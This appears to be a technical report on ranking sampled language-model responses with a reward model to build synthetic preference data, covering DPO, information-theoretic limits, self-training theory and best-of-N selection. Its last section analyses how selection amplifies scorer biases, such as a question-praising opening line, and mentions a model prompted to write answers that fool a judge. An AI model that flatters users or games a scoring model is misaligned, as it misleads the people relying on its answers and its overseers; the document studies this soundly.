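# Using a reward model to rank many sampled responses as synthetic preference data

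## How a reward model turns sampled responses into rankings

Preference data show which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better. Developers train language models on these data to make their answers more helpful, safer or better written. Originally, people made these judgements. In one common synthetic version, a developer samples several responses to a prompt from a language model, scores each with an existing reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences), sorts them by score, and trains on that ranking as if people had given it.

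Ranking sampled responses with a reward model is part of post-training, which follows a language model's initial training on a very large body of text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version September 2026) divides post-training into fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Reward-model rankings are used mainly in preference fine-tuning, where quality is a matter of style and judgement and there is often no correct answer to check against.

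### The models and the formulas

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and so to every possible response. Sampling means drawing a response at random according to those probabilities, so two samples for the same prompt usually differ. Researchers call the model that generates the responses the policy, π, a term from reinforcement learning. The probability it gives to response y after prompt x is π(y | x).

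A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number, the score r(x, y). It learns from human comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between a comparison and a score. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) across all the human comparisons, where r is the score, y⁺ is the response that people chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected. Adding ten to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, so only the differences between those scores are meaningful.

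Some scoring models compare two responses side by side and output the probability that one is better, rather than giving each response its own score. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained both types on human comparisons of summaries. The side-by-side model matched held-out human choices 73.23% of the time, and the single-score model 71.34%. Both rates are close to human agreement in the project that collected those comparisons, where researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

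The older way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning, which raises the policy's expected score while a penalty holds it near its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, now known as DPO. For the policy that solves this problem exactly, the reward of a response equals β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π₀ is a frozen reference copy, normally the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Bradley-Terry uses only differences, so the prompt term cancels, and the loss for one pair becomes

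−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

Training on this loss makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, and it has the strongest effect on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The formula doesn't include how much better y⁺ is or who chose it. Rafailov and colleagues had human labels in mind, and part of their method's appeal was that it needed no separate reward model. The pipelines in this report reintroduce a reward model to label the pairs.

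### From samples to a ranking

The pipeline starts from prompts with no answers or ratings, such as questions that users have typed. For each prompt, the developer samples N responses, called the candidate set, and scores each one with the reward model. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional version, in which the highest-scored response becomes the chosen one, the lowest-scored becomes the rejected one, and five samples per prompt are enough for sizeable gains.

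Take an invented case. The prompt asks why leaves turn yellow in autumn, and the policy produces five responses:

- A, an accurate explanation in three paragraphs, scores 2.1.
- B, an accurate explanation in two sentences, scores 1.8.
- C, mostly right with one wrong detail, scores 0.6.
- D, vague but not wrong, scores 0.5.
- E, about why leaves fall, scores −1.4.

The developer can turn these scores into training data in several ways.

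| Format | Examples from this prompt | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| List with scores | 1 list of 5 | The order and the gaps | Nothing the scoring model put out |
| Ordered list | 1 list of 5 | A > B > C > D > E | The size of the gaps |
| All pairs | 10 pairs | The same order, as separate comparisons | The size of the gaps |
| Knockout tournament | 4 pairs | The winner and the result of each match | Comparisons that the draw never produced |
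| Best-worst pair | 1 pair | A > E | B, C, D and the size of the gap |

Comparing every response with every other yields N(N − 1)/2 pairs from N responses, a tournament yields N − 1, and keeping only the best and worst yields one. For N = 64, that is 2,016, 63 and 1. A tournament suits scoring models that only compare two responses at a time, which is why Zhao and colleagues used one. If A beats B and C beats D while E sits out the first round, and A then beats C and E, the training pairs are A > B, C > D, A > C and A > E, which don't show how B compares with C.

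Discarding the gaps between scores loses useful information. By the Bradley-Terry formula, A beats E with probability 0.97, while C beats D with probability 0.52. If the scores are right, nearly half of all readers would pick D over C, yet the all-pairs format records C > D and A > E as equally certain. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) illustrate the same problem in *LiPO*, a paper on training policies from ranked lists, with two lists scored (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). Any method that looks only at the order treats these lists as identical. Their own method keeps the values, labeling each response in a set of eight with its average probability of beating the others.

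The ten pairs formed from five responses are not ten independent comparisons, since each response appears in four of them. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the pairs from its human rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

The best-worst pair avoids both problems by discarding most of the candidates. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows theoretically how the choice of N affects the resulting preference data. At N = 2, the method is an ordinary comparison of two samples. A larger N widens the typical gap between the chosen and rejected responses but makes comparisons among middling responses scarce. In the example, no training pair includes an answer with one wrong detail.

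### What the rankings train

The simplest use is to train a policy once. The developer samples responses from the starting policy, ranks them with the reward model, and trains the policy on the rankings with DPO or a related loss. The reward model can score all the responses before training begins, so it doesn't have to be held in memory alongside the policy.

The rankings can also be used to train a new reward model instead of the policy. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) trains a base preference model on human comparisons, samples N responses to each unlabelled prompt, and uses the base model to select the best and worst as a pair. It then trains a fresh reward model on the human and synthetic pairs together. This is self-training, an old technique in which a teacher model labels data for a student. It seems circular because the student learns from the teacher's labels,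 including the wrong ones. Pace and colleagues try to limit the effect of these errors by choosing the pair on which the base model is most confident and optionally filtering out pairs with low confidence.

The remaining use, iterative DPO, repeats the cycle. In the version described in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), developers first fit a preference model to an existing set of comparisons. In each round, the current policy generates K responses per prompt, the preference model selects the most and least preferred, and DPO updates the policy. This scheme keeps the preference model fixed, so any fault in it affects the policy again in every round. Generating and scoring new responses each round also takes a lot of compute.

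### Why developers do it

Human comparisons cost more than synthetic ones, but estimates of the difference vary widely. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that a human preference sample costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers, and a synthetic one costs one to two cents. Their synthetic labels came from 32 votes by a language model on each pair, whereas a reward model needs only one pass per response. Generating a large set of candidates adds to the cost, however. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the report on a family of reward models, gives a lower human price of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and its annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At that rate, 100,000 pairs would take most of a year, so time may be as much of an obstacle as money.

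The other motive is to have on-policy data, which *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines as pairs generated by the policy in training or a recent checkpoint of it. Public sets of human comparisons mostly contain responses from other models. Training on them shifts the probability of text that the policy might never write, and may not change what it does write. Zhao and colleagues saw a symptom of this when they trained directly on human comparisons of other models' summaries. The policy's own summaries kept getting longer without reaching a stable length, whereas training on its own ranked samples converged. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual models, isolates the effect by changing only the source of the responses. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses. With responses from another model, aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points over the baseline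 and often nothing.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work in which relying too heavily on on-policy data made training unstable and reduced performance. The order of training also matters. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), a run that starts with on-policy data and finishes with other models' data still has the mismatch.

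During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores only the policy's responses, so Pace and colleagues want to train it on responses of that kind. A human team could compare on-policy responses, but it would have to compare new samples each time the policy changed. A reward model can label the new samples the same day.

### From human rankings to West-of-N and LiPO

Ranking several responses per prompt predates synthetic labels. For InstructGPT, people ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and a reward model was trained on all the resulting pairs. In 2023, several groups used a reward model to rank the responses instead and trained the policy directly on those rankings.

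*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) scored responses from the policy, other models and existing datasets, then penalized the policy whenever it gave a lower-scored response a higher probability per token than a better one. An extra loss term trained the policy to reproduce the top-scored response. The paper calls the method a "best-of-n learner" because the trained policy's average score came close to the best score among the sampled responses. It also tried a second round on fresh samples, an early form of the iterative pipeline.

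SLiC-HF followed a month later with eight samples per prompt, all drawn from the model the policy was initialized from. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) then introduced RSO, which changed which samples are ranked. RSO draws 64 responses per prompt and keeps eight, accepting each with a probability that rises with its score, so that the pairs resemble what a better-trained policy would write.

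A policy can improve by the scoring model's measure and still do worse with human raters. In RSO's evaluation on Reddit summaries, the policy trained on plainly sampled and ranked pairs beat the reference summaries 88.6% of the time according to the scoring model, against 84.4% for a policy trained directly on the human pairs. But when human raters chose the best of three systems, they picked the sample-and-rank policy 10% of the time, the directly trained one 21%, and the version with RSO's selection step 48%. On a dialogue task, raters preferred sample-and-rank to direct training, by 22% to 15%. Whether a gain on the scoring model's measure carries over to human ratings can therefore depend on the task and on how samples are selected before ranking.

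In 2024, West-of-N extended best-worst selection to reward model training. The same year, LiPO reframed policy training as learning from whole ranked lists, with DPO as the special case for lists of two responses.

### What "adding information" can mean

Whether such rankings add information depends on what the word covers, and three senses are easy to run together.

The strictest sense of new information is **new facts about human preferences**, meaning facts the scoring model had not already learned from its own training. A second sense is **facts new to the model being trained**. A policy that has never seen a human comparison can learn a great deal from a scoring model that has seen 90,000, even if nobody learns anything new about people. In the RSO experiments, the scoring model had 11 billion parameters and the main policy had 770 million, so the policy had plenty to learn from it.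 The third sense is **a training signal that is easier to learn from**. The content may be old, but it comes attached to the policy's own responses, in pairs with a wide gap, or in far larger numbers. Liu and colleagues argue for an explicit reward model partly because they think comparing two responses is easier to learn than writing a good one.

The autumn-leaves example shows the difference between the senses. Suppose the scoring model overrates length, and most readers would prefer the two-sentence answer B to the three-paragraph answer A. The pair A > B may then be new to the policy and easy to learn from, but it misrepresents human preferences.

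## Whether the rankings can contain new information about human preferences

Rankings from a reward model can contain new information about human preferences only if that information entered the pipeline after people made the original comparisons. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes this precise. The inequality has limits, and experiments show that rankings can improve a policy even when they contain no new information about human preferences.

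### The data-processing argument

Let H stand for human preferences, D for the comparisons that people made, M for the scoring model trained on D, and K for the rankings that M produces. Each item depends on H only through the one before it:

H → D → M → K

Mutual information, written I(H; D), measures in bits how much knowing D reduces uncertainty about H. Under the data processing inequality,

I(H; K) ≤ I(H; M) ≤ I(H; D).

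The proof, which *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) outlines, is short. There are two ways to split the information that D and K jointly carry about H:

I(H; D, K) = I(H; D) + I(H; K | D) = I(H; K) + I(H; D | K).

The term I(H; K | D) is the information about H that the rankings add for someone who already has the comparisons. It equals zero here because K depends on H only through D. I(H; D | K) can't be negative, so I(H; K) can't exceed I(H; D).

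Suppose a developer wants to know whether most readers prefer short answers or long ones, and starts with even odds, so the full answer provides one bit of information. A comparison by one reader that matches the majority view 73% of the time provides about 0.16 bits. A scoring model trained on that comparison could rank a thousand candidate sets, but all the rankings together would provide at most 0.16 bits. Comparisons by a thousand independent readers would answer the question almost completely.

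Random sampling doesn't remove the limit. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) states that random draws can change how a model explores and trains, but they add information about a source only if they correlate with it. Drawing 64 responses instead of five gives M more text to score, but it doesn't give the developer more evidence about human preferences.

### What the argument leaves open

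The inequality applies only to pipelines in which nothing else carries information about H. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* calls these pipelines "information-closed" and lists things that stop a pipeline from being closed, such as external verifiers and fixed references.

In preference ranking, the scoring model is often an outside source of information. A developer may download a reward model that another group trained on its own human comparisons, and the rankings then carry information that the developer's dataset lacks. Pretraining can also add information, because a scoring model built on a larger language model has learned from more text, including text in which people praise, correct and complain about other people's writing. The inequality still holds in these cases, but D has to include everything the scoring model learned from.

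The other gap is that mutual information describes what an observer with unlimited computing power could extract, and real learners can extract far less. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic, but a person can predict the label only from the plain text. The paper defines a measure that counts only what a given class of predictors can extract, and decrypting the message raises this measure from about zero. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) applies similar reasoning to synthetic data and argues that a learner with limited computing power can learn structure from it even when the older measures show no gain.

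A set of human comparisons might in principle determine which of 25 new summaries people would like best, but a policy that trains on the comparisons once doesn't necessarily learn this. If a reward model trained on the same comparisons does learn it, the policy can then learn it from the reward model's ranking.

### Why a reward model should make no difference in theory

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens when no outside information is added. They first proved that, under ideal conditions, training through a reward model gives the same policy as training directly on the human comparisons.

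The proof relies on the fact that a policy can serve as a reward model. The log-probability it assigns to a response, log π(y | x), is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. Swamy and colleagues call this sum a local reward model. A global reward model is the ordinary kind, with its own output layer.

Their first theorem assumes that global and local reward models can express exactly the same set of scoring functions, and that training always finds the best function in the set. It leaves out the reference policy and instead rewards the policy for entropy, meaning randomness in its outputs. For simplicity, the proof also assumes that each optimum is unique. It then takes three steps:

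1. Fitting a global reward model and fitting a policy directly both minimize the same Bradley-Terry loss over the same set of functions. They therefore find the same function, so the reward model's score r(x, y) equals log π(y | x), where π is the directly trained policy.
2. The policy that maximizes expected score plus entropy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)).
3. Since r(x, y) = log π(y | x), that probability is π(y | x). Training through the reward model returns the directly trained policy.

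A second theorem restores the reference policy and shows that reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from that policy has the same optimum as DPO. It also assumes that the network can represent the policies that would be optimal if any policy were allowed. Neither theorem depends on the number of comparisons or on how well they cover the possible responses.

The data processing inequality only limits how much information the rankings can contain. The theorems make the stronger prediction that ranking new samples with a reward model trained on the same data will leave the final policy unchanged.

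### A test on identical data

Swamy and colleagues then tested the prediction on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia, a family of open language models. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same set of about 92,900 human comparisons. The only difference was that the reward model had one extra linear layer.

For each prompt, the researchers sampled 25 summaries at a temperature of 0.1, a low setting that keeps outputs close to the model's most likely text. They ranked the summaries with the reward model and kept the top and bottom ones as a pair. Then they trained on the pairs with DPO, using the same settings as for DPO on the human comparisons. They drew all the samples before training, so each run had a single round of ranking.

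GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with ones that people had written. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, gives these win rates:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on human pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO on human pairs, two passes | 52.2% | not given |
| DPO on ranked samples from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
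| DPO on human pairs, then on ranked samples from the resulting policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the same number of training steps, the ranked samples beat the human pairs by about six points at both model sizes. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, because a second pass over the human pairs added 2.5 points to the smaller model, while a pass over ranked samples added 9.6. The evaluation used 600 prompts, so a single win rate has a standard error of about two points. The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds.

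A policy might also have learned to produce responses that GPT-4o in particular rates highly. To check this, the researchers measured their own training objective, which combines fit to the human comparisons with closeness to the reference policy. Training on ranked samples still did better on this measure.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* found the same pattern on dialogue data. It relabelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons with a gold reward model built on Mistral-7B. Pythia policies trained with three rounds of iterative DPO beat those trained directly on the labelled pairs, although both methods began with the same data. The gold reward model also evaluated the policies, so differences between human raters can't account for the result.

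At least one assumption behind the theorems must therefore fail in practice. Real training never finds the exact optimum, but Swamy and colleagues consider this an unlikely cause because it affects both methods equally. They examined six other explanations.

### Explanations based on samples, penalties and data

Swamy and colleagues object that the usual explanation, that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves, lacks a mechanism. The labels on the new samples come from a reward model trained on the old data. Given that reward model, one could in theory compute the best policy without sampling.

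*Towards Bridging the Gap* offers some support for this objection. Its DP3O method fits a preference model and then trains the policy on that model's probabilities for the existing response pairs, so it needs no new samples. The paper reports results comparable to those of iterative DPO with about 42% less training time, but still treats on-policy data as a likely part of the explanation.

**DPO on a fixed dataset fails to keep the policy near its reference.** Earlier theoretical work showed that DPO needs comparisons covering a wider range of responses than reinforcement learning does, because it controls the distance from the reference less effectively. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But in earlier studies, adding an explicit penalty to DPO didn't fully close it, and SimPO, a method with no reference policy, performed well. Their own runs used the same form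 of penalty on both kinds of data and still showed a gap.

**Ranked samples may make optimization easier.** Redundant data can sometimes reduce the computation needed to find a solution. For example, filling in more squares of a Sudoku puzzle makes it easier to solve, even when the original squares already determine the answer. If ranked samples worked this way, more of them should help. Adding prompts from the fine-tuning dataset nearly tripled the number of ranked pairs but barely changed the win rate. This counts against the explanation without ruling it out, since the pairs from the original prompts may already have provided all the benefit that redundant pairs can.

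A reward model might learn more than a policy can from the variety in the human comparisons, which covered summaries from many different models. To test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset in which every summary came from the starting policy and GPT-4o chose the winners. Ranked samples from the DPO-trained policy still improved that policy, which would be unexpected if variety explained the gains.

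In the same experiment, however, training on ranked samples from the starting policy worked only about as well as DPO on GPT-4o's labels. Swamy and colleagues call this unsurprising, because the reward model was relabelling the same kind of samples. But the result also fits the on-policy explanation better than they acknowledge. Ranked samples from the starting policy lost their advantage once the original pairs were on-policy, and a gain appeared only after the policy had changed and produced different responses.

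**Reward models generalize better than DPO policies to unfamiliar responses.** The researchers trained global reward models, local reward models and DPO policies on the same data and compared how well each judged summaries. On held-out human comparisons, the global models did best and the DPO policies worst. The order was the same when each model picked the best of N new summaries, and it became clearer as N grew. These results don't explain why models with nearly the same architecture and the same training data differ.

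### Is judging simpler than generating?

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that there is a generation-verification gap, meaning that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, is much quicker than solving the puzzle. If the rule for judging a summary is simpler than the rule for writing one, fewer human comparisons may be enough to learn it. Training on the reward model's rankings then steers the policy towards behaviour that is optimal under some simple judging rule. DPO on the human pairs searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but aren't optimal under any simple rule.

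The theorems assume that reward models and policies can express the same functions, so neither has a smaller set to search. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that neural networks learn simpler functions from fewer examples, even when the networks can represent complicated ones, and they cite several lines of research in support. They also prove that direct training would match the two-stage method if it could search only policies that are optimal for simple reward models, provided the network can represent the relevant solutions. Nobody has a practical way to impose that restriction directly, so Swamy and colleagues see the reward model as a convenient substitute.

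When reward models picked the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the policy did about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one brought no visible improvement. This suggests that judging these summaries doesn't require a large model.

The researchers then looked for tasks on which the advantage should disappear:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, generating should be about as simple as judging. GPT-4o supplied the training comparisons and judged the results on 6,000 prompts. Ranked samples improved the DPO policy by about one percentage point at most.
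- **Matching a reference text.** Here the true reward was ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a reference summary. A perfect judge would need to store the references, and could then produce a perfect summary by copying. Ranked samples brought no improvement. A second pass over the original pairs raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its ceiling.

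The explanation also implies that the advantage should vanish with unlimited human data, since enough comparisons would determine the best policy directly. When the researchers varied the number of comparisons, the advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. They take this to mean that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the best policy. The result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't rule out others.

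*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges part of this account. It compares explicit reward models, which have a separate output layer, with implicit ones, which use the DPO reward β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. Implicit models often judge less accurately than explicit ones. The paper proves that an implicit model doesn't have to learn to generate good answers in order to recognize them, which rules out a natural explanation for the gap.

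Take a task with correct and incorrect answers, and suppose the implicit model must score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ. The theorem shows that this is possible even when

π(correct | x) ≤ π₀(correct | x) · e^(δ/β).

One way to build such a model is to multiply the probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β) and rescale so that all probabilities add up to one. If δ equals β, the factor is about 2.7. If the starting model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new model could then judge perfectly while producing one only about three times in a billion.

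An experiment confirmed that training can produce a model that ranks answers well but fails to generate correct ones. The task was to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Computer scientists widely believe that finding these routes is much harder than checking them. An implicit reward model based on Pythia-1B ranked 99.3% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit one, but it generated no correct cycles.

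Razin and colleagues instead attribute the usual accuracy gap between implicit and explicit reward models to implicit models' reliance on surface wording. Training an implicit model changes the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the score of one response may not raise the score of a paraphrase and can even lower it. An explicit model scores an internal representation of the whole response, and these representations tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

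In a controlled test, the researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both types were 100% accurate on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained 100% accurate, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%.

The difference was smaller in realistic settings, and sometimes it reversed. After training on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat comparisons, explicit models averaged 75.2% accuracy on its test set and implicit models averaged 64.6%. On mathematics and code, which the training data didn't target, implicit models averaged 72.0% and explicit models 62.1%, so explicit reward models are not always more accurate on unfamiliar material.

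These findings weaken one piece of evidence for the generation-verification gap. Swamy and colleagues attributed the lower accuracy of local reward models to the greater difficulty of learning to generate, but Razin and colleagues show that judging doesn't require generating. The ROUGE-L result could also be explained by wording, since ROUGE-L rewards exact words and a model that relies on particular tokens therefore loses little. The two-word result is harder to explain by wording alone, since the proof that implicit models fail on unseen tokens uses single-token responses.

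Razin and colleagues acknowledge that a generation-verification gap could still make DPO produce worse policies, even if it doesn't make those policies worse at judging responses. Under either explanation, an explicit reward model extends the same human comparisons to new responses better than direct training does, without needing new information about human preferences.

### When a student can beat its teacher

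Theory on self-training, the technique behind West-of-N, shows that a student model can sometimes make fewer mistakes than the teacher that labeled its training data. A model trained on the rankings might therefore avoid some of the scoring model's mistakes, though most of this theory concerns ordinary classification.

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studies a student model that learns from a teacher's labels and is also trained to give the same label to neighbouring examples, such as two slightly altered copies of one image. Suppose the teacher mislabels one picture of a dog but gets most similar pictures right. To reproduce the mistake, the student would have to label that picture differently from its neighbours or mislabel them too, and either would be penalised more than disagreeing with the teacher on that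 one picture.

The guarantee needs three conditions:

- **Expansion.** Any sufficiently small set of examples within a class must have a neighbourhood at least c times as large, with c greater than 3.
- **Separation.** Examples from different classes must rarely be neighbours. The fraction of exceptions is μ.
- **A reasonably good teacher.** It must mislabel less than a third of the examples in every class.

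The student's error is then at most

2/(c − 1) × (teacher's error) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

If c = 6, μ = 0 and the teacher mislabels 10% of each class, the student mislabels at most 4%.

A preference comparison can be treated as a classification with two classes, according to which response is better. The single-score reward model in SLiC-HF disagreed with about 29% of held-out human choices. If that is its error rate, spread evenly over both classes, then c can be at most about 3.5, because the theorem caps it at one divided by the teacher's highest error rate in any class. Even with perfect separation, the theorem would then only guarantee reducing the error to about 23%. Some of the 29% reflects disagreement between people, so the reward model's real error rate is probably lower and the possible improvement larger. But standard DPO and reward-model losses have no term that enforces consistency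 between neighbours, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) relaxes the consistency condition. The student only has to give most examples the same label as most of their neighbours, without special training to enforce this. The paper tested the idea on film reviews, using paraphrases as neighbours. A very crude teacher labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents texts by meaning.

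The student corrected the teacher's errors on negative reviews but not on positive ones. Among negative reviews that the rule covered, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and the student at most 4% across five training runs. Among positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%. The student also classified reviews that contained neither word, with error rates of at most 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones.

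Their theory accounts for the difference. Let α be the teacher's error rate in a class, d the rate at which the student disagrees with the teacher, and v a measure of how well correctly labelled reviews connect to mislabelled ones through paraphrases. For a student that is fully consistent across neighbours, the bound on its error is

d + α(1 − 1.5v).

This is lower than the teacher's error when d is less than 1.5vα. For negative reviews, d was 0.12, below the threshold of about 0.14. For positive reviews, d was 0.29, above the threshold of about 0.25, so the theory didn't guarantee any correction.

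The choice of student matters as well. Lang and colleagues point out that a classifier that only counts words could fit the rule perfectly by giving weight only to "incredible" and "horrible". It would copy every mistake and learn nothing about reviews without those words. The SentenceBERT student couldn't fit the teacher's labels exactly, and its pretraining gave it information about language that the rule lacked. Because that information came from outside the teacher's labels, the student's improvement is consistent with the data processing inequality.

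For reward-model rankings, the theory suggests that a student is more likely to correct scattered mistakes than consistent ones. If a scoring model undervalues a good answer because of one odd phrase, it may score paraphrases of that answer correctly, and those scores can outweigh the error. But if the scoring model favours longer answers, as in the autumn-leaves example, it will probably rank paraphrases of the long and short answers the wrong way round too, because they will usually differ in length by about as much. The student then has few correct neighbours to learn from.

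## How choosing the best and worst of N changes label errors

A developer who pairs only the highest- and lowest-scored of N responses gets labels with far fewer random errors, but more of those labels reflect whatever the reward model consistently overrates. Two worked examples show both effects.

### When the errors are random

Suppose every response has a true quality G and a score P. Across the responses to a prompt, both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation ρ is 0.5. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, use this model to analyse the choice of a single best response. They split quality into a part that the score captures and a part that it misses:

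G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · Z,

where Z is random and independent of all the scores. Picking the top score doesn't favour a high or a low Z, so the expected quality of the pick is ρ times the expected top score. By symmetry, the lowest-scored response is expected to be equally far below average.

The same split gives the reliability of a best-worst pair. Let R be the gap between the top and bottom scores. The gap in quality is 0.5R plus the difference between two independent random terms, which has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.75), or 1.22. The chance that the chosen response really is better is therefore

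Φ(0.5R / 1.22) = Φ(0.41R),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z.

At N = 2, the average chance is exactly 1/2 + arcsin(0.5)/π, or about 67%, a little below the 71% to 73% at which the SLiC-HF scoring models matched human choices. At N = 8, the average gap R is 2.85, which gives Φ(1.16), or about 88%. At N = 64, the average gap is 4.69, which gives about 97%. These last two figures are approximations because they use the average gap and ignore how much the gap varies between candidate sets. Allowing for that variation lowers the figure for N = 8 to about 86% and barely changes the one for N = 64.

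The share of wrong labels falls from one in three to about one in 33, even though the scoring model is no better. Most random errors occur between responses with similar scores, and choosing only the best and worst responses drops those comparisons. The theorem behind West-of-N relies on a related effect. However, selection gives fewer labels per sample. From 64 responses, a developer can get either one pair that is almost certainly labeled correctly or 32 separate pairs, of which about 21 are labeled correctly.

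### When the scoring model overrates a feature

Suppose the scoring model always ranks a response first if it has a certain feature, for example an opening line that praises the user's question. This line is unrelated to quality and appears in 1% of the policy's responses.

A candidate set contains no such response with probability 0.99^N, so the chosen response has the line with probability

1 − 0.99^N.

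This is about 5% at N = 5, 47% at N = 64 and 87% at N = 200. The rejected response has the line only if every candidate does, which happens once in 10,000 sets at N = 2 and practically never at larger N. In the student model's training data, the line therefore appears almost only in chosen responses.

If the sampling budget is fixed, the number of affected pairs doesn't rise as N grows. With 12,800 responses, N = 2 gives 6,400 pairs, of which about 127 have the line in the chosen response. N = 64 gives 200 pairs, of which about 95 do. But the N = 2 dataset also has thousands of other pairs that show what else makes a response better, while the N = 64 dataset has only about 105.

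Most real biases are milder than this one. Suppose instead that the score has a correlation of 0.3 with length, and that length is unrelated to quality. Replacing 0.5 with 0.3 in the formula from the first example gives the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer. The table shows the results of each calculation for the same values of N.

| N | Average score gap | Pairs in the right order, random errors only | Chosen response has the praise line | Chosen response is longer |
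|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 67% | 2% | 60% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 83% | 5% | 70% |
| 8 | 2.85 | 88% | 8% | 74% |
| 64 | 4.69 | 97% | 47% | 85% |
| 200 | 5.49 | 99% | 87% | 89% |

Selection strengthens every trait that goes along with the score. Quality is one such trait, and so is anything the scoring model wrongly rewards.

Both effects can occur in one dataset, where a check of label accuracy can miss the bias. Suppose a scoring model has the random errors of the first example and also overrates the praise line. At N = 64, a chosen response with the line is of average quality, but its partner is the lowest-scored of the other candidates and probably poor. Roughly 80% of these pairs are in the right order, as are about 89% of pairs across the whole dataset, up from 66% at N = 2. A person who checked the labels would prefer the N = 64 data, even though nearly half of its chosen responses contain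 the praise line and almost none of its rejected ones do.

Reddy M and Karmakar's own experiments show that the bell-curve model can be far off. In one, the task was to find a short program that turned given inputs into given outputs, and true quality was the share of eight test cases that a program passed. The scoring model was a simple regression that used only which instructions a program contained. When the researchers selected programs by running them, average quality rose from 0.08 at N = 1 to 0.83 at N = 2,048. When they selected by the learned score, quality peaked near N = 512 and then fell to 0.10, while the scores of the selected programs kept rising. In a larger version of the task, quality levelled off instead of falling. The bell-curve model predicts neither result, since in that model a larger N always helps.

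It can also be too pessimistic. When language models judged code that had real unit tests, their scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the test results. Yet at N = 32, selection by those scores achieved 74% of what a perfect judge would have, because the scores were good at identifying the top responses even though they were otherwise a poor guide. A language model asked to write answers that would fool the judge failed, but picking high-scoring answers from ordinary samples produced a gap of 0.53 between the judge's score and the true one. Selection can therefore expose a scoring model's mistakes even when the policy isn't trying to exploit them.

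### What the easy pairs leave out

Wide gaps have another cost. The pairs most likely to be right are the ones that the scoring model already finds easy.

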